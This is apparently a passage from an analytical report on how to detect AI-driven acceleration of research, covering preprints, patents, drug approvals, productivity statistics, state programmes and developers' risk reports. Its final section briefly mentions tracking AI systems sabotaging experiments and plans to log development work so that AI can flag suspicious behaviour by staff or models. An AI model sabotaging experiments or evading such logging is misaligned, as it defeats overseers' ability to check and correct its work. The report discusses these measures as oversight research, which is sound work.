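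Measures of novelty can also mislead. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers had become far less "disruptive" since 1945. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on. Critics replied that much of the fall came from old papers whose reference lists were missing from the database, because a paper with no recorded references gets the highest score. AI tools could also distort this measure by making it easy to add references, which would make papers look less disruptive even if the research were just as original. Citations also take several years to accumulate, and many may now come from AI-written papers.

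### Patents

A patent application is stronger evidence of useful technology than a preprint, because it suggests that somebody expects to profit from the idea. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 3.7 million applications filed worldwide in 2024, about 5% more than in 2023. Applications had grown by roughly 3% a year over the previous decade, so one slightly faster year is little evidence that the trend has changed.

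Patent counts also depend on government policy. China's patent office receives about half of the world's applications, and for years Chinese local governments paid people to file them. When China began to put more weight on quality, its filings fell by about 9% in 2019, which lowered the world total for the first time in a decade. This drop didn't mean that Chinese scientists had become less inventive. AI makes applications easier to write, so a future surge could be as misleading as the one in preprints.

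Patent counts can also miss an acceleration in research. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. The United States can also order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication would harm national security, and about six thousand such orders are in force. If companies turn to trade secrets for fear of AI-assisted copying, patent numbers could fall while research speeds up. Patents are also a poor way to detect automation. American law allows only people to be inventors, so companies have a reason to emphasise what their staff contributed.

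### Clinical trials and new medicines

Medicine has better statistics than most fields because companies need permission to test drugs in people and again to sell them. In the United States, a company that wants to start human tests files an investigational new drug application. The Food and Drug Administration's annual report, *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), reports just over 3,000 of these applications in 2025, similar to recent years. The agency also received about 12,300 trial protocols (the detailed plans for individual studies), roughly 5% more than in 2024. If AI were greatly increasing the supply of promising drugs, these figures should rise well before approvals do, and so far they have hardly moved.

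Approvals of novel drugs, whose active ingredients the FDA has never approved before, are easier to interpret than counts of papers, because a company cannot win approval with easily produced text alone. From 2016 to 2025, the FDA approved 22, 46, 59, 48, 53, 50, 37, 54, 50 and 46 novel drugs, an average of 46.5 a year. These counts exclude vaccines and gene therapies, which another part of the agency handles.

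Suppose AI permanently raised the average by 20%, to 55.8 a year. How long would it take to distinguish that from luck? If approvals arrive at random, the yearly count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average, or about 6.8. A rise of 9.3 is therefore only a little larger than an ordinary good year. Let $r_0$ be the old average over $m$ years and $r_1$ the new average over $n$ years. The increase has an 80% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance when

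$$r_1 - r_0 \ge 2.8\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{m} + \frac{r_1}{n}}.$$

With ten years of old data, $n$ is about nine years. If analysts knew the old average exactly, they would need about five years.

The number of years of new data needed depends heavily on 2016, when the FDA approved only 22 drugs, partly because it had already approved several of that year's candidates in late 2015. Without 2016, the counts vary slightly less than the random model predicts, and five years of new data would be enough. If years like 2016 are a normal part of the series, its standard deviation is 10.4, and ten years of old data are too noisy for any realistic number of later years to be enough.

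The wait before the first extra approval is longer still. Companies commonly take three to six years to get from an idea to the first test in people, and about ten more to reach approval. If AI began to produce 20% more good candidates in 2026 and also cut the first stage to two years, the extra drugs would start to be approved around 2038, and nine years of data would be complete at the end of 2046. A doubling of approvals would show up within a year, but that year would still be about 2038. AI could have an earlier effect if it helped with drugs already in trials, for example by finding patients who are likely to benefit.

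A rise of about this size seems to be happening already. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. The total had reached 57 by 24 November, according to Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), a small tracking site that checks its count against the agency's. At that pace the year would end with about 63, or 36% above the ten-year average. If approvals arrived at random around that average, the chance of at least that many in a year would be about 1%.

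But language models almost certainly did not cause it, because most of these drugs were in development long before ChatGPT. Eli Lilly, for example, licensed the weight-loss pill orforglipron in 2018. The FDA approved it this April after a review of about 50 days, under a new scheme for drugs the agency considers a national priority. Laafon also counts eight approvals in the twelve days from 13 to 24 November, which suggests that the timing of decisions matters a good deal.

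Changes at the FDA may explain more. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) describes repeated leadership changes and heavy staff losses. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that approvals are "lagging indicators" of how well the agency was working months earlier. Disruption in one year could delay some decisions until the next, making a recovery look like a boom. The calculation above can show that approvals have risen but not why.

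### Batteries, solar cells and chips

Cost and performance curves show how a technology's price and capabilities change over time. The average price of lithium-ion battery packs across all uses, from vehicles to grid storage, fell by about 16% a year between 2013 and 2023, from about \$800 per kilowatt-hour to about \$140, according to surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF. It then fell by 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, to \$108. The large drop in 2024 came mainly from cheaper lithium, a surplus of battery factories and a switch to a cheaper chemistry that was already decades old, so it is not good evidence that research had accelerated. Solar panel prices also roughly halved in 2023, because Chinese factories were making far more panels than customers were buying.

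Costs can also fall faster because factories produce more. The price of solar panels has long fallen by at least 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. At exactly 20%, the price falls by about 7% a year if that total doubles every three years, and by almost 11% a year if it doubles every two. This can happen without any change in research, so anyone looking for an effect of AI has to account for production first.

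Performance is a cleaner measure than price. The record efficiency of solar cells with a layer of perovskite on silicon rose from 28% in 2018 to almost 35% in 2025, about one percentage point a year, with no obvious jump since 2023. Independent laboratories certify these records, so a company cannot set one by writing more papers or patents. A tenfold acceleration would be hard to miss, because it would bring the cells close to their theoretical limit, somewhere above 40%, in about a year.

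Transistor density on chips shows no acceleration. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, began volume production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, about three years after the previous generation. The new chips fit only about 15% more transistors into the same area. At the historical pace of 35% a year, the gain over three years would have been almost 150%. Chip prices can even rise, as they did in late 2025, when demand from AI companies made memory chips much more expensive.

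### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital cannot explain. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of both:

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_Y - \kappa\,g_K - (1-\kappa)\,g_L$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\kappa$ is the share of income that goes to capital owners. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, with $\kappa$ at 0.4, then TFP grows by 0.8%. This remainder reflects new technology, but also better management, good harvests and errors in the other figures.

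Total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business outside farming grew by roughly 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2007 and 0.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in 2024 at about 1.3%, which is faster than the 2007 to 2019 average but no faster than the 1995 to 2007 average, when firms were adopting the internet. It is probably too early for AI-accelerated research to have contributed much to the 2024 growth.

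TFP growth in a single year is weak evidence of a change in trend, because it often moves up or down by more than a percentage point. Firms keep workers and machines partly idle in a recession and use them fully in a recovery. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, analysts would need about 13 years of data to detect a permanent rise of one point, even if they knew the old average exactly. For a rise of half a point, they would need more than 50. The explosive growth in some of the economic models would be visible much sooner, but by then it would be obvious without TFP data.

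Building datacentres in the current boom raises output and capital together, so it can lift output per worker without any new discoveries. Firms also spend time reorganising their work around AI, and statisticians mostly do not count this as investment, so measured productivity may dip before it improves.

TFP has a more basic weakness as an indicator of the balance of power. National accounts usually value defence at what governments spend on it, because it has no market price. If a navy became twice as good at finding submarines on the same budget, measured output would stay the same.

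### Which series could give warning

The times below are rough judgements of how long a real acceleration in research would take to produce a sign strong enough to take seriously. They assume a large change, such as a doubling of the rate of progress. Smaller changes would take longer to show up.

| Series | Recent value | Time to a useful sign | Likely false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 40,363 on arXiv in September 2026, up 51% in a year | Months, but only after experts check quality | Cheap text |
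| Certified performance records | Almost 35% for perovskite–silicon solar cells in 2025 | About a year | One lucky advance |
| Citations and novelty | AI papers cited more, but on narrower topics | 3 to 5 years | Who chooses to use AI |
| Patents | 3.7 million applications in 2024, up about 5% | 2 to 4 years | Subsidies |
| Applications for human trials | Just over 3,000 in the US in 2025, little changed | 2 to 5 years | Changes in funding |
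| Battery and solar prices | \$108 per kilowatt-hour for battery packs in 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Cheap materials or too many factories |
| New medicines | 57 in the US by 24 November 2026 | More than 10 years | Changes at the regulator |
| TFP | About 1.3% growth in the US in 2024 | More than 10 years | Recessions and recoveries |

Only the first two measures in the table, preprints and certified records, could show an acceleration within a year. The number of preprints has already departed from its earlier trend, but AI can inflate it more easily than any other measure in the table. Certified records are much harder to inflate, but they exist only for technologies that laboratories can test quickly and have a reason to publicise. That excludes sonar, for example, because governments do not publish their best results.

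Rises in several statistics, in the expected order, would be more convincing than a jump in any one of them. For batteries, that might mean certified gains in energy stored per kilogram in 2027, more patents on the same chemistries by 2029, and packs on sale in the early 2030s that held more energy even when lithium was expensive. A rival government that waited for those packs to go on sale would be responding to research several years old.

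## Early and hidden signs: what to watch in laboratories, companies and state programmes

People who work in a laboratory can notice research speeding up years before the change appears in public statistics. They know when the team buys robots, or when a test that used to take a month takes three days. Secret programmes produce such signs too. But few outsiders can see these signs, and laboratories often have reasons to exaggerate or hide them.

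### Metrics from AI research

The most detailed list of such signs is for AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies to track, including test scores, staff surveys and records of AI systems sabotaging experiments. Some of these metrics would work in almost any science.

One early sign is a change in the list of what AI systems may do without human approval. The list might include changing live code or starting a training run at an AI company, or ordering ingredients or heating a furnace in a chemistry laboratory. It changes early because a laboratory has to decide what to allow before it hands over the work. The list can mislead if people approve everything else without looking.

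Surveys and time records can also be used outside AI research, though less well. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, so survey answers need to be checked against measured results. Chan and colleagues suggest software that infers what researchers are doing from their screens, but it would miss work done away from a computer, such as a chemist's experiments at the bench.

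Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. The equivalent outside AI is to compare its effects on offensive and defensive research. If AI sped up submarine detection much more than submarine quieting, second-strike forces would be less safe even if both fields were advancing.

Other metrics need changing for use outside AI. Chan and colleagues measure the share of an AI company's research budget that goes on computing, which should rise as machines replace people. But many laboratories already spend heavily on equipment that doesn't replace people. If a laboratory with \$6 million of salaries and \$4 million of equipment costs buys a \$5 million microscope, its equipment share rises from 40% to 60% without any automation. A useful version of the metric would count only spending on AI computing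 and robots.

Another metric is how much computing a model needs to reach a given test score. A laboratory could instead count the experiments it needs to reach a given result. It would be a real gain if searches like the Chicago team's for battery electrolytes soon needed two rounds of tests rather than seven.

Staff numbers are a poor guide to automation in any field. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so a company may hire more people while AI takes over many of their tasks. The ten laboratories of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science had a record 28,445 staff in 2026, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*, but this is not evidence against automation, and the department was promoting AI harder than ever that year.

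Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, and that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. A laboratory with a grant to automate its work has an incentive to overstate it, so outsiders would need to audit both.

### Spending, speed and cost

Laboratories must buy computing time and robots before using them, so this spending is among the earliest signs. Spending on computing is hard to interpret, because the same chips can simulate an alloy or train a chatbot. Robot orders are more specific, but they also depend on how well the drug industry is doing. Sales at Tecan, a Swiss maker of laboratory robots, fell by 13% in 2024, even as AI was spreading quickly through science.

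Once the equipment is running, the best measure of automation is the share of a project's duration that requires no human work. The share of tasks automated would overstate progress if people still had to do the slow tasks. Waiting time needs a separate count, because furnaces cooled overnight without supervision before AI too.

The time from hypothesis to result measures speed directly, but it can easily look too short in a young programme. A programme that began in January can report in December only on projects that took less than a year, because its slower projects are still running and don't appear in the average. To avoid this, a funder can follow every project that started in the same year and report how long it takes for half of them to produce a result. The funder also has to compare similar projects, since a laboratory can improve its figures by asking easier questions.

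Cost per confirmed result is harder to manipulate:

$$\text{cost per confirmed result} = \frac{\text{cost of all attempts} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{number of results that others confirm}}$$

Suppose a laboratory spends \$1,000 on each of 100 new materials it claims to have made, other scientists spend \$5,000 checking each claim, and 20 claims hold up. Each confirmed material has cost \$30,000. If AI makes the attempts ten times cheaper, that figure falls only to \$25,500. It would fall much further if AI improved the choice of materials and 60 claims held up, or if checking became cheaper. By this measure, the A-Lab's 41 reported successes would count for little until other chemists agreed on what the lab had made.

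### The Genesis Mission

The American Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the largest public programme that could produce such figures. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, experimental facilities and data with AI models. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. The country spends about \$1 trillion a year on research and development.

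Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research productivity has been falling by about 5% a year, and another decade of that would leave it at 59% of its starting level. Doubling it instead would put it at 3.4 times the level that trend would produce. That would be an extraordinary acceleration, but officials have not said they mean this measure or settled on another.

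Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports that when a congressman asked about the mission's progress in December 2025, Gil listed computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. None of these measures counts discoveries. In February 2026, the Department of Energy asked more than 400 university and charity leaders for better measures. Its *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records a consensus that papers and citations are poor, late indicators. Participants preferred new capabilities, validated models and technology that reaches practical use. They estimated that discoveries usually take around 20 years to have an impact, so a discovery made in 2030 would have its impact around 2050, some 15 years after the mission's deadline.

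IFP argues in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the programme has too many aims for anyone to judge it, having started with 26 when the Manhattan Project had one. Some of Gil's narrower aims do have dates. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives 2028 for quantum computers that are not prone to errors, the 2030s for commercially viable fusion plants, and a decade for training 100,000 scientists and engineers. The first two would be easy to recognise, but achieving them would not show how much AI had contributed.

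The executive order provided no money. By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than \$5 billion and companies another \$2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if they spent it all in one year, the total would be less than 1% of American research spending. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for \$1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about \$468 million.

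Zhang reports that the first \$320 million of Genesis awards seemed to include AI programmes planned earlier, some of which had opened to applicants in 2024. An observer who tracked only the Genesis budget could therefore mistake relabelled programmes for a surge in research. There have also been reports that Gil's office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, which he disputes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

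The department chose 278 projects in July 2026, and the total had reached 297 by October. Most started within a few months of each other, so they would make a good group to follow from start to finish. Some have aims that outsiders could check. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes one that would cut chip-design processes from months to minutes, and another that would free hundreds of research hours a year at a rare-isotope facility.

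So far the programme has reported few results. Officials told a workshop in 2026 that AI agents had designed parts for prototype flight vehicles and engineers had checked the designs, cutting production from years to months. *Escape Velocity*, which Lin and Stewart wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that supports the programme, repeats this account without giving cost figures or a comparison with a similar vehicle designed without AI. It also reports that the system cannot yet run the whole cycle of experiment and revision by itself. Officials plan for it to do so over several days in 2027, and for whole facilities to improve themselves by 2028.

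Gil also told Congress that AI models run 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that a rival who adopted them first would be "1,000x better". The first claim is plausible for some calculations, but the second leaves out the slower steps in the rest of the research.

### AI in the weapons laboratories

Three of the Genesis Mission's laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, look after American nuclear weapons. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, and Livermore uses advanced computing and sensors to track the spread of weapons. A law passed in July 2025 gave \$115 million to the agency that runs these laboratories to speed up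 its work by using AI.

These announcements show that weapons scientists have access to strong models, but access is only weak evidence of acceleration. Staff might use a model mainly to summarise reports or write code. The evidence would be much stronger if AI systems proposed most of the designs that went on to physical tests, or if design studies that used to take the laboratories a year now took weeks. The government could track both, but it would probably keep the figures secret.

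Putting the best AI models in weapons laboratories makes it dangerous for a rival to look for this sign by hacking. CSIS notes that classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, while AI training and data storage often take place in less restricted systems nearby. An intruder who wanted only a company's AI model might appear to be spying on nuclear forces, and the United States might respond much more harshly than it would to ordinary industrial theft.

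### China's programmes

China has several programmes for AI in science. In 2023 its science ministry and main research funder began one that covers subjects such as chemistry, drug development and new materials. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 lists science first among six areas. The plan's best-known target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting that target would show that AI is widely used, but not how fast research is advancing.

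Lin and Stewart call AI+ a diffusion strategy, meant to spread AI through manufacturing and the rest of the physical economy. They add that China set up a National Data Administration to organise the state's data, while nobody in the American government has that job for scientific data. If Ding is right that spreading a general technology matters more than inventing it, China's strategy may affect the balance of power more than a few celebrated discoveries would. But Lin and Stewart want more money for American laboratories, so they have a reason to stress China's strengths.

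China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan, or roughly \$500 billion, on research and development in 2024. It does not appear to publish a total for AI in science, so a comparison with the Genesis budget would be guesswork. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports the researchers' claim that China has moved towards close coordination between its armed forces and its AI industry. If so, even a published civilian total would leave out part of the effort.

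In 2023, a robotic chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei reportedly made a catalyst from Martian meteorites that could help produce oxygen on Mars. It picked the recipe from more than 3.7 million possible mixtures in about six weeks, a task the team estimated would take a person 2,000 years. That estimate assumes the person would try every mixture, which no chemist would do. The result shows that China had capable robotic laboratories by 2023, but it is weak evidence of how much faster Chinese chemistry research is advancing.

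### When scientists stop publishing

Scientists can reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, February 1941) urged the Soviet government to work on military uses of atomic energy, citing recent papers, most of them foreign. By then, such papers were becoming scarcer. Leo Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1939, but a rival group in Paris published its results anyway. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back sensitive fission papers, and papers on the discovery of plutonium did not appear in the *Physical Review* until 1946.

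Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, noticed a gap in published research on fission in 1942, while serving in the Red Army. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found nothing on the subject from Britain, the United States or Germany in the previous two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

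Retellings have simplified the story. The library lists *Physical Review Letters* among the journals he searched, but it began in 1958. The gap was also shorter than two years, since the *Physical Review* had printed a report of Flerov's own discovery in mid-1940. His inference was right about the United States and Britain, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work. The silence gave him good reason for suspicion, but the Soviet leadership also had agents who could explain it.

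Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, so the later gap in publications could not have been chance. It was harder to tell why they had stopped, because many had moved to radar and other war work. Today a group may also stop publishing because it has lost its funding or wants to protect a product.

When several groups in the same narrow field stop publishing, that is much stronger evidence of secrecy than when only one does. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a government has made a topic secret. If it has, there is a 95% chance that each group working on the topic will stop publishing. If it hasn't, each has a 10% chance of stopping for its own reasons. The chance that the topic is secret then rises to about 16% if one group stops, and to about 95% if three out of three stop. This assumes that the groups' ordinary reasons for stopping are unrelated. A funding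 cut across the whole field could make all three stop without any secrecy.

AI makes scientists' silence in the journals a less reliable sign of secret work. The flood of preprints hides any drop in a field's total output, so analysts have to track individual researchers. A government could also have AI write harmless papers under the names of people who had moved to secret work. And if AI systems did most of the research, few scientists would need to stop publishing.

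### Unexplained purchases and tests

Turning a discovery into a weapon takes materials and tests, which are harder to hide than ideas. In 1943 the Soviet Union asked the United States for uranium under the wartime aid programme, a hint that it had an atomic project. The Americans let some through, partly because a refusal would have shown how much uranium mattered to them. Both sides were trying to learn from the purchase without revealing their own projects.

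A present-day equivalent might be a navy buying far more superconducting wire than its known projects need, or chartering ships that can lay sensors on the seabed. Suppliers and customs officials would see this first. Such activity often has an innocent civilian explanation, since hospitals use superconducting wire in scanners and telephone companies lay undersea cables.

Tests are more conclusive but come later. The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test because an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific a few days later. Missile and submarine trials are visible to satellites or nearby ships. By then the research is over, and a rival has only the production and training period in which to respond.

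### Twelve indicators

The table assumes a large acceleration and a physical technology that takes about ten years to get from idea to use. The lead times and thresholds are the author's proposals, except for the dates of national research goals, which are official. Crossing one threshold would justify a closer look, and crossing several would be fairly strong evidence.

| Indicator | What it shows | Years before use | Who can see it | What could fake it | Reading that would count as acceleration |
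|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for science | Capacity for analysis and simulation | 8–10 | Datacentre owners | New labels for old work | Fourfold growth in two years within one field |
| Orders for laboratory robots | Plans for more experiments | 8–9 | Makers, customs officials | A boom in the drug industry | 50% above trend for two years, outside the drug industry |
| Hiring and spending | A shift from people to machines | 7–9 | Employers, funders | Budget cuts, new buildings | Twice the confirmed results with no more staff |
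| AI permission lists | Trust in AI to act alone | 7–9 | Laboratories, auditors | Rules that differ from practice | Several large laboratories let AI run week-long experiments without approval |
| Share of working time without people | Automation | 7–9 | Laboratories, auditors | Counting tasks or idle waiting | 90% across a whole type of project |
| Time from hypothesis to result | Speed | 6–8 | Laboratories, funders | Easy questions, unfinished projects left out | Half the earlier time for similar projects |
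| Cost per confirmed result | Useful output | 6–8 | Funders | Weak checks | Half the earlier cost within three years |
| AI access in weapons laboratories | Possible military use | 5–9 | Governments, sometimes the public | Office use, publicity | AI proposes most designs that reach physical tests |
| Publications that stop | Secrecy | 3–8 | Anyone | Funding cuts, trade secrets | Three leading groups in one narrow field within a year |
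| Unexplained purchases | Preparation for production | 2–5 | Suppliers, intelligence agencies | Civilian demand, stockpiling | Three times the known civilian need |
| Unexplained tests | A nearly finished weapon | 0–3 | Satellite owners, nearby states | Decoys, exercises | A new type of test, or twice the usual number |
| National research goals | Progress on a named problem | 0–5 | Anyone, if results are public | Goals that change | Independent testers confirm success two years early |

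Most of the earliest signs are visible only to the laboratory and its funders. A rival government would usually have to rely on signs such as laboratories going quiet, purchases and tests, which leave it less time to respond. Companies and funders could narrow this gap by reporting some of their internal figures. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies share their most sensitive data with governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. That would help a government understand its own laboratories, but it would not reassure a foreign rival.

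For codebreaking, the lead times in the table shrink to months or less, and there are no unusual purchases or tests to notice. The people who search for codebreaking methods often work for intelligence agencies and publish little, so it would not stand out if they stopped publishing.

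## Expert judgement: developers' risk reports, outside reviews and forecasts

Most early signs of faster research are visible only inside laboratories, so outsiders depend partly on what insiders choose to disclose. AI companies know the most about what their models can do, but they also sell those models and decide which evidence to release. Anthropic regularly publishes a rating of the risk from automated research, and the rating is supposed to cover fields such as energy and weapons as well as AI.

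### Anthropic's threshold and its two tests

The rating refers to Anthropic's "Automated R&D in key domains" threshold. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, which took effect in July 2026, a model crosses this threshold by fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power.

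Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would give two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

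Both tests measure only AI research. A model that let battery chemists do ten years' work in one year would fit the general description of the threshold but pass neither test, unless it also sped up AI research. Anthropic says that AI research probably suits its models' current strengths, that it can assess this field more easily than others, and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly. It therefore treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it.

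Crossing the threshold would call for several safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also recommends that every leading developer be able to protect its models from theft by the most capable states and stop its own employees, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Restricting employees in this way addresses the danger of a small group seizing power within a state. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

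### The February rating and METR's review

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not do all the work involved. Its own tests already provided only weak evidence for this. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had been prepared to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6. However, it failed more than half of 45 hard software problems. None of these tests covered energy, robotics or weapons.

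That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and software around it. Staff said the model could not manage an ambiguous task for a week by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The median respondent reported a doubling, while Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that AI progress had been fairly steady for a year.

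METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest answer available to the 16 staff surveyed was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

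The survey's wording may also have steered respondents. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and respondents read in the first sentence that the survey was one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called these problems minor, but they all push toward a low rating.

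Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not question the 11 whose answers suggested low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

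Even a unanimous survey of 16 people is weak evidence about a large company. If 17% of the staff disagreed with the rest, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, given the results of its 2025 trial with programmers.

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate AI research. METR's most important objection was that progress could become much faster without full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Outside AI, a weapons laboratory whose scientists still chose every project could similarly gain a long lead over its rivals if AI did most of the remaining work.

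METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. This evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a public model, although a secret weapons programme would not have reported its success. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out.

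### The August rating

In its second report, in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", according to a news item on the trading site Webull. It is unclear whether this was an increase, because the February report gave "very low" as its overall rating but also said that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes the August rating as unchanged. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticises the levels for having no strict definitions. Without them, readers cannot tell whether "low" means a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

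Anthropic's loss of confidence is easier to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. Claude was now writing a large majority of the code Anthropic put into use. Anthropic said this help had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

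It also had a new test, CoBench, in which a model must find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. thezvi reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5.

These scores suggest that a gap remains, but they are hard to turn into a forecast. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the scores understate how many ordinary problems the models can handle. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a model could reach 85% and still be unable to choose a promising project. The 85% figure is Anthropic's own judgement, as is the 0.6 that Opus 4.6 had passed in February.

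The most useful part of the August report for judging the balance of power is its interview-based check on fields outside AI. One person working in robotics estimated that AI had made research there about 10% faster. At that rate, a ten-year project would finish about 11 months early. In biotechnology, AI had so far done little to shorten development, because physical steps limited the pace and companies had not reorganised their work around it. Anthropic also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, and mostly found it too early to see an effect.

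Such interviews are weak evidence, since a single robotics researcher cannot represent the field and people in secret weapons programmes would not have talked. But the answers match the controlled tests and public statistics, which also show much less acceleration where work depends on physical experiments. METR had suggested stronger ways to compare fields, such as randomised trials or tests of AI against human experts in each field.

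### What other developers track

The other two leading American developers also have thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Highest threshold for AI research | Research outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all its research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Names energy, robotics and weapons but has no test for them; separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
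| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost; a separate level covers roughly doubled AI progress | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks |

The thresholds have similar names but require different speed-ups. OpenAI's top level requires roughly a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for a doubling. OpenAI also has a lower level, "high", for a model that helps its researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI assigned this level to GPT-6.2 Astra.

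None of the three companies has a test for faster research on energy, materials, robotics or conventional weapons. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A state that gradually pulled ahead in submarine detection might cause no harm on that scale for years, and nobody has a good way to measure the risk.

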